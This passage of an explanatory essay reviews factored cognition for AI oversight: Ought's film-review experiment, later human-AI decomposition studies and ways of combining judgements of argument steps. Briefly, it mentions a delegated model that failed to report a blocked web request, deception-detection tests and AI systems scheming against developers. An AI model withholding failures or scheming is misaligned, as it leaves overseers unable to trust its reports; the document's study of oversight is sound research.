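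There is better evidence that the judges noticed some difference between true and false claims. Ought looked for trees with at least one very weak step, defined as one where the 25th percentile of the judges' credences was below 25 percent. Nine of the 25 false claims had such a step, compared with one of the 24 true claims. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction less than once in 100 tries, but this analysis was also exploratory.

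The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, but they tended to accept them. Their average credence was above 50 percent even for most false claims. This probably explains why the best setting relied on the lowest credence. When most people tend to accept a step, one person who strongly rejects it may have seen a problem that the others missed.

The rule is fragile, though. If each judge has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly giving a sound step a very low credence, at least one of four judges will do so about 19 percent of the time, and at least one of ten will do so about 40 percent of the time. Ought didn't fix the number of judges per step, so some steps had more chances to fail than others.

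The test also provides little evidence that splitting an argument further helps. The judges assessed 34 of 49 claims correctly with subclaims, and 33 of 51 with a few quotations and no subclaims. The judges who assessed a root claim against its subclaims also had more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims plus the rebuttals. Ought says its results don't show whether the two versions differ.

Some judges weren't fully isolated either, because there were too few participants and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked people whether they had picked up context from other steps and excluded the judgements of those who said yes, but this misses anyone who picked up context without noticing. Ought also doesn't report a comparison group of ordinary judges who read the whole review and assessed the same root claims. Without one, it is hard to know how many of the errors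 came from isolation and how many from claims that were hard to judge.

### Two false claims that got through

One false root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. But Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, and the full review makes this fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one has finished college.

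The second expert knew all this but had only 200 characters of quotation in which to show it, and the evidence was scattered through the review. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the supporting quotation and $t$ the full text, Ought describes the pattern as

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

So the claim is more likely than not given the quotation, but very unlikely given the whole review. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough to correct the impression, but in other cases the context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. More careful judges wouldn't have helped much, because they still couldn't have seen the information they needed.

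The other claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite China's ban on the film. It had four subclaims, paraphrased here:

- The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the political controversy around its reception.
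- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these subclaims establishes that the political statement is what pleased the reviewer, although together they sound convincing. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judge of the step from the subclaims to the root claim saw both, and so could have spotted the gap without reading the review.

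The second expert could probably have explained the problem in one sentence, but the rules allowed only quotations, and the review contained no sentence stating that the argument about it was incomplete.

### Why the verdicts went wrong

For a closer look at the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. It lists nine wrongly accepted trees, though its published precision and accuracy imply eight. Several causes could contribute to the same error, so the counts below overlap:

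| Cause of a wrong acceptance | Trees | Ought's proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 | Rebuttals in the expert's own words, better training |
| A step was too complex | 8 | More practice, smaller steps and so larger trees |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Rebuttals in the expert's own words, training on figurative language |
| The root claim was not clearly false | 3 | Several people check the root claim first |
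| The expert chose poor rebuttal quotations | 2 | Quality control of rebuttals |

The judges also wrongly rejected 12 trees:

| Cause of a wrong rejection | Trees | Ought's proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Deeper trees |
| The truth of the root claim was unclear | 5 | Several people check the root claim first |
| The tree gave too little clear evidence | 3 | Quality control of trees |
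| The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Quality control of trees |
| Subclaims were too specific | 3 | Quality control of trees |

Three of the wrong acceptances and five of the wrong rejections involved root claims whose truth was in doubt, so the judges may have been right in those cases. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve wrong rejections, so even an expert who has read the text and is trying to help can find it hard to write a good tree.

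Indirect evidence is a harder problem. In one film review, a paragraph describes Ruth, who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver who blows smoke at the traffic behind him, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph gives readers a good impression of the film, but no single sentence praises it. Ought expects deeper trees to handle such cases. They might, but each extra subclaim would still have to express part of an effect that comes from reading the whole paragraph.

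Reducing one of the two most common causes of wrong acceptances can increase the other. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but they make a larger tree with more links between claims, and the argument about the Chinese film failed at one of those links. Letting experts write their own rebuttals seems more promising, because it would address that case directly and could also help with the activists. But the judge would then have to decide whether to believe the rebuttal, whereas a quotation does at least appear in the review. Ought had tried none of these remedies when it published the results.

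It also planned to tighten the experiment by choosing the analysis in advance, having people write root claims before anyone thought about trees, recruiting more participants, and perhaps starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

No later experiment seems to have repeated Ought's test with people who each see only one step. Evans (2020) announced the results in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive. He asked whether Ought had followed them up, but nobody replied.

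The closest later work gives people parts of a question to answer but also shows them the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a language model split hard questions into an average of 8.9 subtasks. It sent people the subtasks on which it was least confident, about a fifth of them, and combined all the answers. Participants saw the full list of subtasks. (The paper is inconsistent about whether they also saw the model's proposed answers.)

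The effect on accuracy depended on the material. Compared with people answering whole questions unaided, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that needed web searches, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on a very difficult academic test. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on three tests of spotting deception. Each figure comes from at most about 30 questions. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human judgement, because the model passed only 0.5 percent of those subtasks to people.

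The deception tests failed because the model's subtasks missed the question it had to answer, a problem Ought's judges would recognise. When given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might be acting suspiciously, the model made subtasks about the gardening. None of them asked whether the system was acting suspiciously, so good answers to all of them didn't help.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on a much larger scale, with 3,957 questions and 416 raters across all the methods they compared. The model stated the overall objective, explained how each subtask related to it, and filled in the answers it was confident about. Groups of three raters were right on 64.5 percent of questions with this help and 62.5 percent without it. But on the questions the model got wrong when working alone, they were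 right 21.8 percent of the time with the help and 36.2 percent without it.

That is a bad tradeoff for a supervisor, who needs people most when the AI system is wrong. But the likely cause is the answers the model filled in, not the splitting. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96 percent of subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish cause and effect.

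People do judge single steps in mathematics, but with far more context than Ought's judges had. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of programs that check proofs, mathematical experts marked AI-written solutions step by step with the official solution available. Further reviewers then checked the marks in three rounds, and the whole process took more than 500 hours. This work can't show whether a person could assess one step without seeing the others.

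### The dispute over dividing up thought

By August 2022, Ought had moved on to Elicit, a research assistant that divides work among language models. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, it might use a model to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. In *AMA Ought*, an online question-and-answer session that month, staff weren't sure who else was still studying factored cognition. They mentioned that John Wentworth, who had just published a harsh critique of the idea, had implied that new researchers were interested in it.

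Wentworth and other sceptics argue that factored cognition has already been tested in ordinary workplaces, with poor results. If people could reliably split hard thinking into small independent jobs, companies would save a lot of money by doing it. In practice, colleagues spend much of their time explaining things to each other, because a good solution to one part of a project often depends on knowing about another. Maria's cheapest option might be Hill Road and a bicycle, but the person whose job is to look up the bus fare has no reason to suggest a bicycle.

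Sceptics accept that some work divides well, such as building cars on a production line. But they object that a general method of supervision has to work on nearly every problem, including the parts of those problems, and that one part nobody can divide may be enough to make the method fail.

An earlier experiment seems to support them. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems in late 2018. Each had ten minutes before handing over notes and code to the next person. The programmers started 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes.

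The relay is weaker evidence than it looks. The programmers spent a total of 48 hours on it, or 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many attempts therefore ended for lack of time as well as lack of ideas. The programmers were also new to this way of working, and Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion about its efficiency. One programmer remembered making the most progress when an earlier participant had left a clear, separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

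Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of one AI system, unlike office workers, would have no careers to protect and no rival departments. They also argue that developers could work out a good way of dividing tasks once and use it in every copy, and could run far more copies than any human organisation has workers.

The sceptics answer that most people in organisations are already trying to help, and that even small, friendly companies struggle to coordinate. They think the main obstacle, which shared goals don't remove, is getting the right information from one person to another. People could also pass a persuasive mistake up the tree because each of them finds it convincing.

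Recent work on AI agents gives this answer some support. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied systems in which one language model assigns searches to another. In one case, the first model requested economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The second couldn't open the page because the site blocks automated visitors, but it didn't report this, so the first kept making requests that failed for the same reason. Such repetition was more common with two models than with one. Office politics can't explain the repetition, but better reporting between the models might fix it, and *Lost in Delegation* treats some of these problems as fixable.

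Shah points out that amplification needs a person who can find a good way to split a problem, while debate leaves this to the AI systems. Office workers and relay players also have to find their own splits, and someone stuck on a hard problem often doesn't know what to ask next. Evidence from companies and relays therefore counts more heavily against amplification than against debate.

Ought's film test is closer to the debate case, because experts who knew the whole review wrote the trees and the judges only assessed them. False claims had very weak steps much more often than true ones did, which is a better result than you would expect from the sceptics' account of office life. But the experts still couldn't always convey what they knew in a few dozen words, which is the obstacle the sceptics had in mind.

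*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) takes the more moderate view that splitting a task could still be worthwhile, as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. It expects experts to still disagree on some subtasks, even though schemes for scalable oversight assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. One such subtask is deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to whether a newer system is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Whether the parts are easier to judge in AI safety research is an open question. Ought's experiment can't answer it even for film reviews, because no comparison group judged the same claims after reading the whole review.

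## How do judgements of leaves combine into a verdict on the whole?

The percentile and threshold in Ought's film test were part of its aggregation rule, the rule that turns judgements of leaves into a verdict or score for the whole. Any scheme that splits an argument needs such a rule, and the right one depends on what the supervisor wants to know.

### Four rules on one argument

Suppose a judge is checking the argument that Hill Road will cost Maria less than Mill Lane. The judge is 95 percent sure of each rent and 90 percent sure that Maria can walk to work from Mill Lane, but only 60 percent sure that the bus pass costs £60, because the fare table the judge found is two years old. The judge passes any leaf that seems more likely true than false.

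| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of leaves supported | 4 of 4, or 100% | How much of the text is right? |
| All leaves must hold | passes | Did the judge reject anything? |
| Weakest step | 60% | How doubtful is the most doubtful leaf? |
| Multiplied probabilities | 49% | How likely is it that every leaf is true, if the leaves are independent? |

All of the argument's leaves count as supported, yet it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is false. If the judge's confidence in the leaf about the bus fare dropped to 40 percent, the fraction of leaves supported would be 75 percent, the product of the confidences would be 32 percent, and the argument would fail the rule that all leaves must hold.

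False claims in a biography don't undermine the true ones, so FActScore scores a biography by the fraction of its claims that are true. Someone who reads a biography with 95 true claims out of 100 has still learned 95 true things. The steps of a proof, however, depend on each other. If one step in 100 is invalid, the proof may establish nothing, so a score of 99 percent would be misleading.

Maria's argument is somewhere in between. If the bus pass costs £65, Hill Road is still £35 cheaper. If Maria can't walk from Mill Lane, she would have to pay a fare there too, and Hill Road would look even better. Under a rule that every leaf must be true, the argument fails in both cases, though its conclusion is true. A false leaf means that this argument hasn't established the root claim, but the claim may still be true.

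An answer can also score well on the fraction of supported claims by saying very little. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number $K$ that a full answer would have, capped at 1. With $K$ set at 32 for biographies, a biography with eight claims, all supported, scores 100 percent on the fraction but 25 percent on recall.

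Their program also calculates a probability for each leaf from all the evidence, even when it conflicts. In their example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, which gives the claim a probability of 32 percent. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 59 percent. But the program counts every leaf above 50 percent as supported, so a leaf at 51 percent adds as much to the score as one at 99 percent.

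Marinescu and colleagues offer another score that does use the probabilities, the average of $-P \log P$ over the leaves, and they treat a response as more truthful the closer its score is to zero. But the formula also approaches zero as $P$ does, although they say that a response whose leaves are all certainly false would score infinity. With base-10 logarithms, a response whose leaves each have a 1 percent chance of being true scores 0.02, which is better than the 0.04 for a response whose leaves each have a 90 percent chance.

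The philosopher Pollock (2001) defends the rule of the weakest step in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*. He holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest part, and he counts inferences as parts along with premises. If the judge's figures are probabilities, though, the weakest step sets only an upper limit on the chance that all Maria's leaves are true, in this case 60 percent. The lower limit is 40 percent, which is what remains after subtracting the judge's doubts about the four leaves (5, 5, 10 and 40 percent) from 100. That range is fairly informative for four leaves, but for 100 leaves at 99 percent each it runs from 0 to 99 percent.

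### How errors grow with the number of leaves

For anything like a proof, the natural rule is that all leaves must hold. It is hard on long arguments, even sound ones. If a judge passes a sound leaf with probability $s$, and mistakes on different leaves are independent, a sound argument of $n$ leaves survives with probability

$$s^n$$

With $s = 0.9$, a sound argument with 4.2 leaves, the average number of steps in Ought's trees, survives about 64 percent of the time. A sound argument with 100 leaves survives about one time in 38,000.

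The obvious remedy is to give each leaf to several judges and go with the majority. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, use the standard formula for this. If each of $m$ judges (an odd number) is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

For sound leaves, $p$ is the 0.9 above. The table shows how often a sound argument then survives:

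| Judges per leaf | Chance that a sound leaf passes | 4.2 leaves | 20 leaves | 100 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 64% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.972 | 89% | 57% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.991 | 96% | 84% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.999 | over 99% | 98% | 91% |

Assigning nine judges to each leaf would make wrongful rejection of a 100-leaf argument fairly unlikely, but it would take 900 judgements. The gain also depends on the judges making different mistakes, as Huang's specialists and their AI checker mostly did.

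Suppose instead that each sound leaf has a 2 percent chance of containing a phrase that every judge misreads and therefore rejects. The judges make their other mistakes independently, and each still passes 90 percent of sound leaves, so a test of any one judge would show no difference. A majority of five now passes 97.5 percent of sound leaves instead of 99.1 percent, and an argument of 100 sound leaves survives only 8 percent of the time instead of 42. Adding judges can never raise its chances above $0.98^{100}$, or 13 percent, so the supervisor would do better to pay someone to rewrite the misleading phrases.

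Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a majority can still be more reliable than one person when the same opinion leaders sway the voters, as long as the influence isn't overwhelming. The majority is more reliable here too, at 97.5 percent compared with 90 percent for one person, but that is still not reliable enough for 100 leaves in a row.

### The chance that a bad leaf gets through

So far every leaf has been sound. Suppose that exactly one of the $n$ leaves is false, and that a judge catches a false leaf with probability $d$. The whole argument passes only if the judge of that leaf misses the error and the other judges pass all the sound leaves, which happens with probability

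$$(1-d)\,s^{\,n-1}$$

With $s$ and $d$ both at 0.9 and one judge per leaf, a completely sound argument with 100 leaves passes about 27 times in a million, and one with a single false leaf passes about three times in a million. The ratio between these rates is $s/(1-d)$, which is 9 here and doesn't depend on $n$. Adding sound leaves to both arguments therefore makes acceptance rarer without making it better evidence that an argument is sound.

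Independent panels do improve the ratio. With five judges per leaf, the sound argument passes 42 percent of the time and the flawed one 0.4 percent, so the ratio is about 116.

However, 0.9 is a generous figure for catching errors. Huang's specialists caught between 53 and 73 percent of the errors planted in research reports. At 53 percent, one judge misses a false leaf 47 percent of the time, and a majority of five independent judges misses it 44 percent of the time. If the error is so subtle that each judge has only a 40 percent chance of catching it, the majority does worse than a single judge, missing it 68 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

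A supervisor could let any one of the five judges veto a leaf, which is close to what Ought did when it used the lowest credence. If each judge has a 53 percent chance of catching the error, all five would miss it only 2 percent of the time. But all five would pass a sound leaf only 59 percent of the time, so a sound argument of 4.2 leaves would be accepted about one time in nine.

### True claims and false answers

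The same arithmetic applies to ordinary text from AI systems. Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 questions to four models in the versions available in May 2026, and an automated checker labelled the claims in the answers. If every claim has the same independent chance $q$ of being false, the share of answers with at least one false claim should be $1-(1-q)^n$. The table compares this prediction, calculated from the published averages, with the share that the checker found:

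| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim, predicted | Answers with a false claim, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.03 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.47 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.86 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.00 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |

A model whose claims are about 96 percent true can still have at least one false claim in two out of five answers. The rule for combining judgements also affects which model ranks last. Claude has the highest rate of false claims, but Grok, which makes more claims per answer, has a larger share of answers with at least one false claim.

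All four models did 15 to 22 percent better than predicted. One likely reason is that false claims bunch together, so the same number of them falls in fewer answers. For example, an answer that gives the wrong year for a treaty may also be wrong about how long the treaty has been in force and which government signed it.

Differences in length would have a similar effect even if errors were independent. Suppose half of Claude's answers had four claims and the other half had 30, for an average of 17. At a false-claim rate of 4.3 percent, about 45 percent of answers would contain a false claim, which accounts for most of the gap. Wilde and colleagues also worked out the rate for each answer before averaging, so one false claim counts as 25 percent in an answer with four claims but 2.5 percent in an answer with 40. If short answers tend to have higher rates, the published average overstates the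 share of claims that were false. We can't tell from the averages alone how much each cause contributed.

If judges' mistaken rejections are bunched in a few arguments, perhaps because one strict judge handled all the leaves of each, more sound arguments will survive than $s^n$ predicts.

The observed shares include the checker's own mistakes. It tended to reject claims that the specialists accepted, although Wilde and colleagues estimate that roughly 85 percent of its "false" labels were correct or at least defensible. If one rejected claim is enough to fail an answer, even a checker that wrongly rejects one true claim in 200 would fail about 8 percent of answers made up of 17 true claims.

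Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox. In 1952 the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in a preface for the errors in his book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains, D. C. Makinson used this apology in 1965 to show that an author can reasonably believe every statement in a book and also believe that at least one of them is false, even though these beliefs can't all be true.

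The paradox depends on the principle that anyone who rationally believes two things may rationally believe both together. Henry Kyburg had already rejected that principle because of lotteries. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing, but one must win. (Multiplying the probabilities wrongly gives a 37 percent chance that they all lose, because the tickets aren't independent.) Similarly, a judge can pass each of 100 leaves at 99 percent confidence and still doubt the whole argument without contradicting herself. If she reports only "pass" for each leaf, the supervisor won't learn of that doubt.

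### Voting on the parts or on the whole

When several judges assess the same argument, there is another choice to make. They can vote on each leaf, or each can reach a verdict on the whole and they can vote on that. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate the difference with a court case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which by law requires a valid contract and a breach of it:

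| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, every judge reasons correctly from their own views, but the verdict depends on what the court votes on. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins if it votes on liability.

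With three premises, voting on the parts can produce a verdict that nobody holds. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so two of the three accept each premise, although all three oppose the sacrifice.

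List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. No procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent individual judgements, give every judge equal weight, settle every claim by the same rule using only the votes on that claim, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A group must therefore drop at least one of these requirements. If it votes only on the premises, for example, it ignores its members' views of the conclusion.

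However, *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma can't arise if the judges line up along a single dimension. Suppose three judges differ only in strictness, so each accepts everything that a stricter judge accepts. The middle judge is then always in the majority, so the majority's verdicts match hers and are consistent if hers are.

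In factored cognition, each judge sees only one leaf, so nobody can vote on the whole argument. The supervisor has in effect chosen to have judges vote on the parts, and won't find out if every judge would have rejected the whole.

### Which vote finds the truth?

Voting on each premise separately is often a good choice. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) considers judges who are right about each of two premises 65 percent of the time, independently. If both premises are true, a judge accepts both, and therefore the conclusion, only $0.65^2$, or about 42 percent, of the time. Adding judges makes a vote on the conclusion less accurate, because each judge is more likely to reject the true conclusion than to accept it. With 101 judges, the majority accepts it only about 6 percent of the time, while separate votes on the premises get both right more than 99 percent of the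 time.

The advantage reverses when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. List gives the example of a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe. Suppose one part is faulty and 70 of the board's 100 experts believe that there is a fault somewhere, but 30 of them blame a valve, 20 a seal and 20 the wiring. The board votes 70 to 30 to pass the valve, and 80 to 20 to pass the seal and the wiring. It therefore concludes that the shuttle is safe, though 70 experts would have judged it unsafe.

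An AI system's report could produce the same pattern. Several judges might sense that something is wrong with a long argument, but each might suspect a different step. A majority vote on each step would then overrule all their suspicions. When a conclusion needs every premise, a majority that accepts the whole must also accept each part, but majorities can accept each part even when most judges reject the whole. Voting on the whole therefore accepts fewer false conclusions but also rejects more true ones. A supervisor who mainly fears approving a bad argument has some reason to collect both votes and look closely at any case where the two differ.

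It also matters whether the supervisor needs the right verdict or the right reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a committee deciding whether to give a lecturer tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. Suppose that she is good at research but not at teaching, and that a committee member is right about each 60 percent of the time. He can correctly vote no by being right about both, by wrongly thinking that she is bad at both, or by mixing the two up. The chance of a correct vote is

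$$0.6^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4^2 = 0.76$$

but he is right about both only 36 percent of the time. Such lucky mistakes help a vote on the whole more than a vote on the parts. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the whole can do better when the committee is small, its members aren't very competent and few candidates deserve tenure. If only verdicts reached for the right reasons count, voting on the parts always does better in their model.

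Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, extend this result to a broad class of voting procedures, still assuming independent and equally competent judges. They also point out that the reasons for a decision don't always matter. A council might reject a harbour because it expects the harbour to lose money, then learn that the harbour would have made money but ruined a marine reserve, so the decision was right anyway. Similarly, a developer who wants only to block a bad plan needs only the right verdict, but one who wants to train an AI system on the step that went wrong needs the judges to find that step.

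### Judging by parts in forecasting

Researchers on forecasting have tested people's estimates of whole quantities against estimates built from parts. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people for quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some people estimated the quantity directly, and others estimated several components that the researchers had chosen, which multiplied together to give the answer. The table shows the typical factor by which individuals were wrong, so 1 would be perfect and 2 means twice or half the true value:

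| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
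| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting questions into parts greatly improved people's estimates of some very large numbers they had little feel for. Estimates improved for five of the six large quantities in the study, though only three of those improvements were statistically significant. Splitting made estimates worse for three of the four small quantities.

MacGregor and Armstrong say that splitting should work when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts don't tend to be in the same direction. If someone overestimates two parts by 20 percent each, their product is 44 percent too high, since $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet these conditions, because people were as uncertain about each part as about the total and their errors weren't independent.

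This is partly encouraging for supervisors, because a long argument is presumably hard to judge as a whole. But when a person multiplies estimates, one that is too high can offset another that is too low. Errors don't cancel this way in a chain of leaves that must all hold, because wrongly accepting one leaf doesn't correct for wrongly rejecting another.

Forecasting whether something will happen is a closer parallel, but there is little evidence on whether splitting such forecasts helps. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of the common practice of listing the steps an event requires and multiplying their probabilities. It relies largely on a 2006 review, which found that few studies of any kind of splitting had included a control group that forecast the whole directly. The review also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts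 are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra judgements tire people. The post suggests that four forecasters could run a small test in under six hours.

Critics cited in the post, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that multiplying steps reliably makes events look too unlikely. One way this can happen is that people forget that the steps are connected. The correct formula for two steps is

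$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where the last term is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ is true. Suppose both of Maria's rents come from a letting agent's website that has an 80 percent chance of being up to date, and that both rents are wrong if it isn't. Two judges who each see one rent would both say 80 percent, and the product is 64 percent. The chance that both rents are right is still 80 percent, because if one is right, so is the other. A person who sees both leaves can notice that they come from the same website. Judges who see only one leaf each can't make that correction, so whoever combines their answers has to make it for them.

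## How can splitting a claim hide an error?

Judges can get every leaf right and still approve a false text. Sometimes the error is in a detail that the split removed, such as which person a sentence was about or which of two events came first, and sometimes it is in a cost or cause that never became a leaf. Larger panels and better voting rules don't help with these errors, because the judges haven't made any mistakes.

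### The right claim about the wrong person

Suppose a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson wrongly says that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A decomposer replaces "she" with her name and produces the leaf "Ann Jansson was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". The leaf looks complete, but a judge who looks it up may find a page about a different Ann Jansson, who competed in athletics, and mark the leaf as true.

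Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use this example to argue that an atomic claim can be too small to check. They propose two criteria for rewriting one. The first, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim to mean, when read alone, exactly what the original meant in its text. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is specific enough here. The second, minimality, limits how much the decomposer adds. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite $m$, the best rewrite is

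$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Adding that Jansson was born on 6 May 1957 would identify her beyond doubt, but few documents about her career give her birthday, so fewer could support the whole claim. A molecular fact is a claim with enough detail to identify its subject and no more than that requires.

Taken literally, the formula can't rank rewrites of a false claim because no accurate document supports any of them. The decomposer has no advance information about which claims are false, so it has to estimate which description most documents would include.

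Gunjal and Durrett used 812 claims from *Factcheck-Bench* to test what happens when a decomposer adds too much detail. One rewrite turned a claim about an album's release in 2018 into a claim about the release of the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. A document that gives the date without calling the album a compilation supports the original claim but not the rewrite. They had a language model write documents with gaps like this and counted how often a document supported the original but not the rewrite. This happened for 3.9 percent of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 13.4 percent with a simpler one.

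Some of the extra words were necessary. "Taxes are due by 15 April" needs "in the US", for example, even though that makes it harder to support. After setting such cases aside, the researchers found unnecessary words in 1.7 percent of claims from the cautious prompt and 9.6 percent from the simple one, and put the average at about 6 percent. If these problems were independent, an answer with 15 claims would have at least one about 60 percent of the time. The judge could then reject a claim about a date, for example, because of the word "compilation".

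A second experiment tested what happens with too little context. It used 726 claims from machine-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. An automated checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. Gunjal and Durrett counted it as right only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page:

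| Version of the claim | Average length in words | Right on supported claims | Right on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a cautious prompt | 9.9 | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 15.6 | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 81.5% | 38.8% |

All three kinds of rewriting helped, but the checker still passed most of the unsupported claims. The published rates imply that about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported. The checker caught roughly 26 of these in their atomic form and 45 in their molecular form.

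Gunjal and Durrett also read 25 claims in each version. They judged that 13 of the molecular claims had the right amount of context, compared with six from the cautious prompt and four from the simple one. The cautious prompt left 19 claims ambiguous, while the simple prompt added too much context to 14. Even the best method therefore included too much or too little context about half the time, though 25 claims is a small sample.

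### What happens when context goes back in

Splitting takes information out of a sentence and decontextualisation puts some of it back, so the two steps pull against each other. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, combined them in several ways and applied each combination to the same biographies from 12 language models. The checker was the same throughout:

| What the checker judged | Average score |
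|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 33.0% |
| Atomic claims, rewritten to stand alone | 46.0% |
| Claims split from sentences that already stood alone | 44.6% |
| Atomic claims, with the rewritten version shown as context | 46.4% |
| Claims split from sentences that already stood alone, with the sentence shown as context | 61.5% |

Changing the treatment of context moves the average by 28 points, compared with only two or three points earlier from changing the prompt that splits the text.

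In a related comparison of claims before and after rewriting, the added context changed the checker's label for about 19 percent of them. Roughly 16 percent went from false to true. In nearly half of those, the rewriting had replaced a pronoun, so the checker had probably labeled a true claim false because it was unclear who "she" referred to.

Only about 3 percent went from true to false, but these should worry a supervisor because they include errors that the split had hidden. The checker accepted the claim "She wrote for the school's newspaper", but rejected it once the rewrite named her as Nikole Hannah-Jones and the school as Wesleyan University. It also accepted that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor, then rejected the claim once the rewrite named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*.

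Rewriting can also introduce an error. In a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the claim "He began his wrestling career" is true. The rewritten claim gave his real name as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, which is another wrestler's name, and the checker rejected it. A judge who sees only the rewritten claim cannot tell whether the career or the name is wrong.

DnDScore, the method Wanner and colleagues propose, shows the checker both versions and asks it to judge only the short one. This gives the right result for the wrestler, the newspaper and the sitcom. The division is sensible because the longer version identifies the subject without adding to what the checker has to verify.

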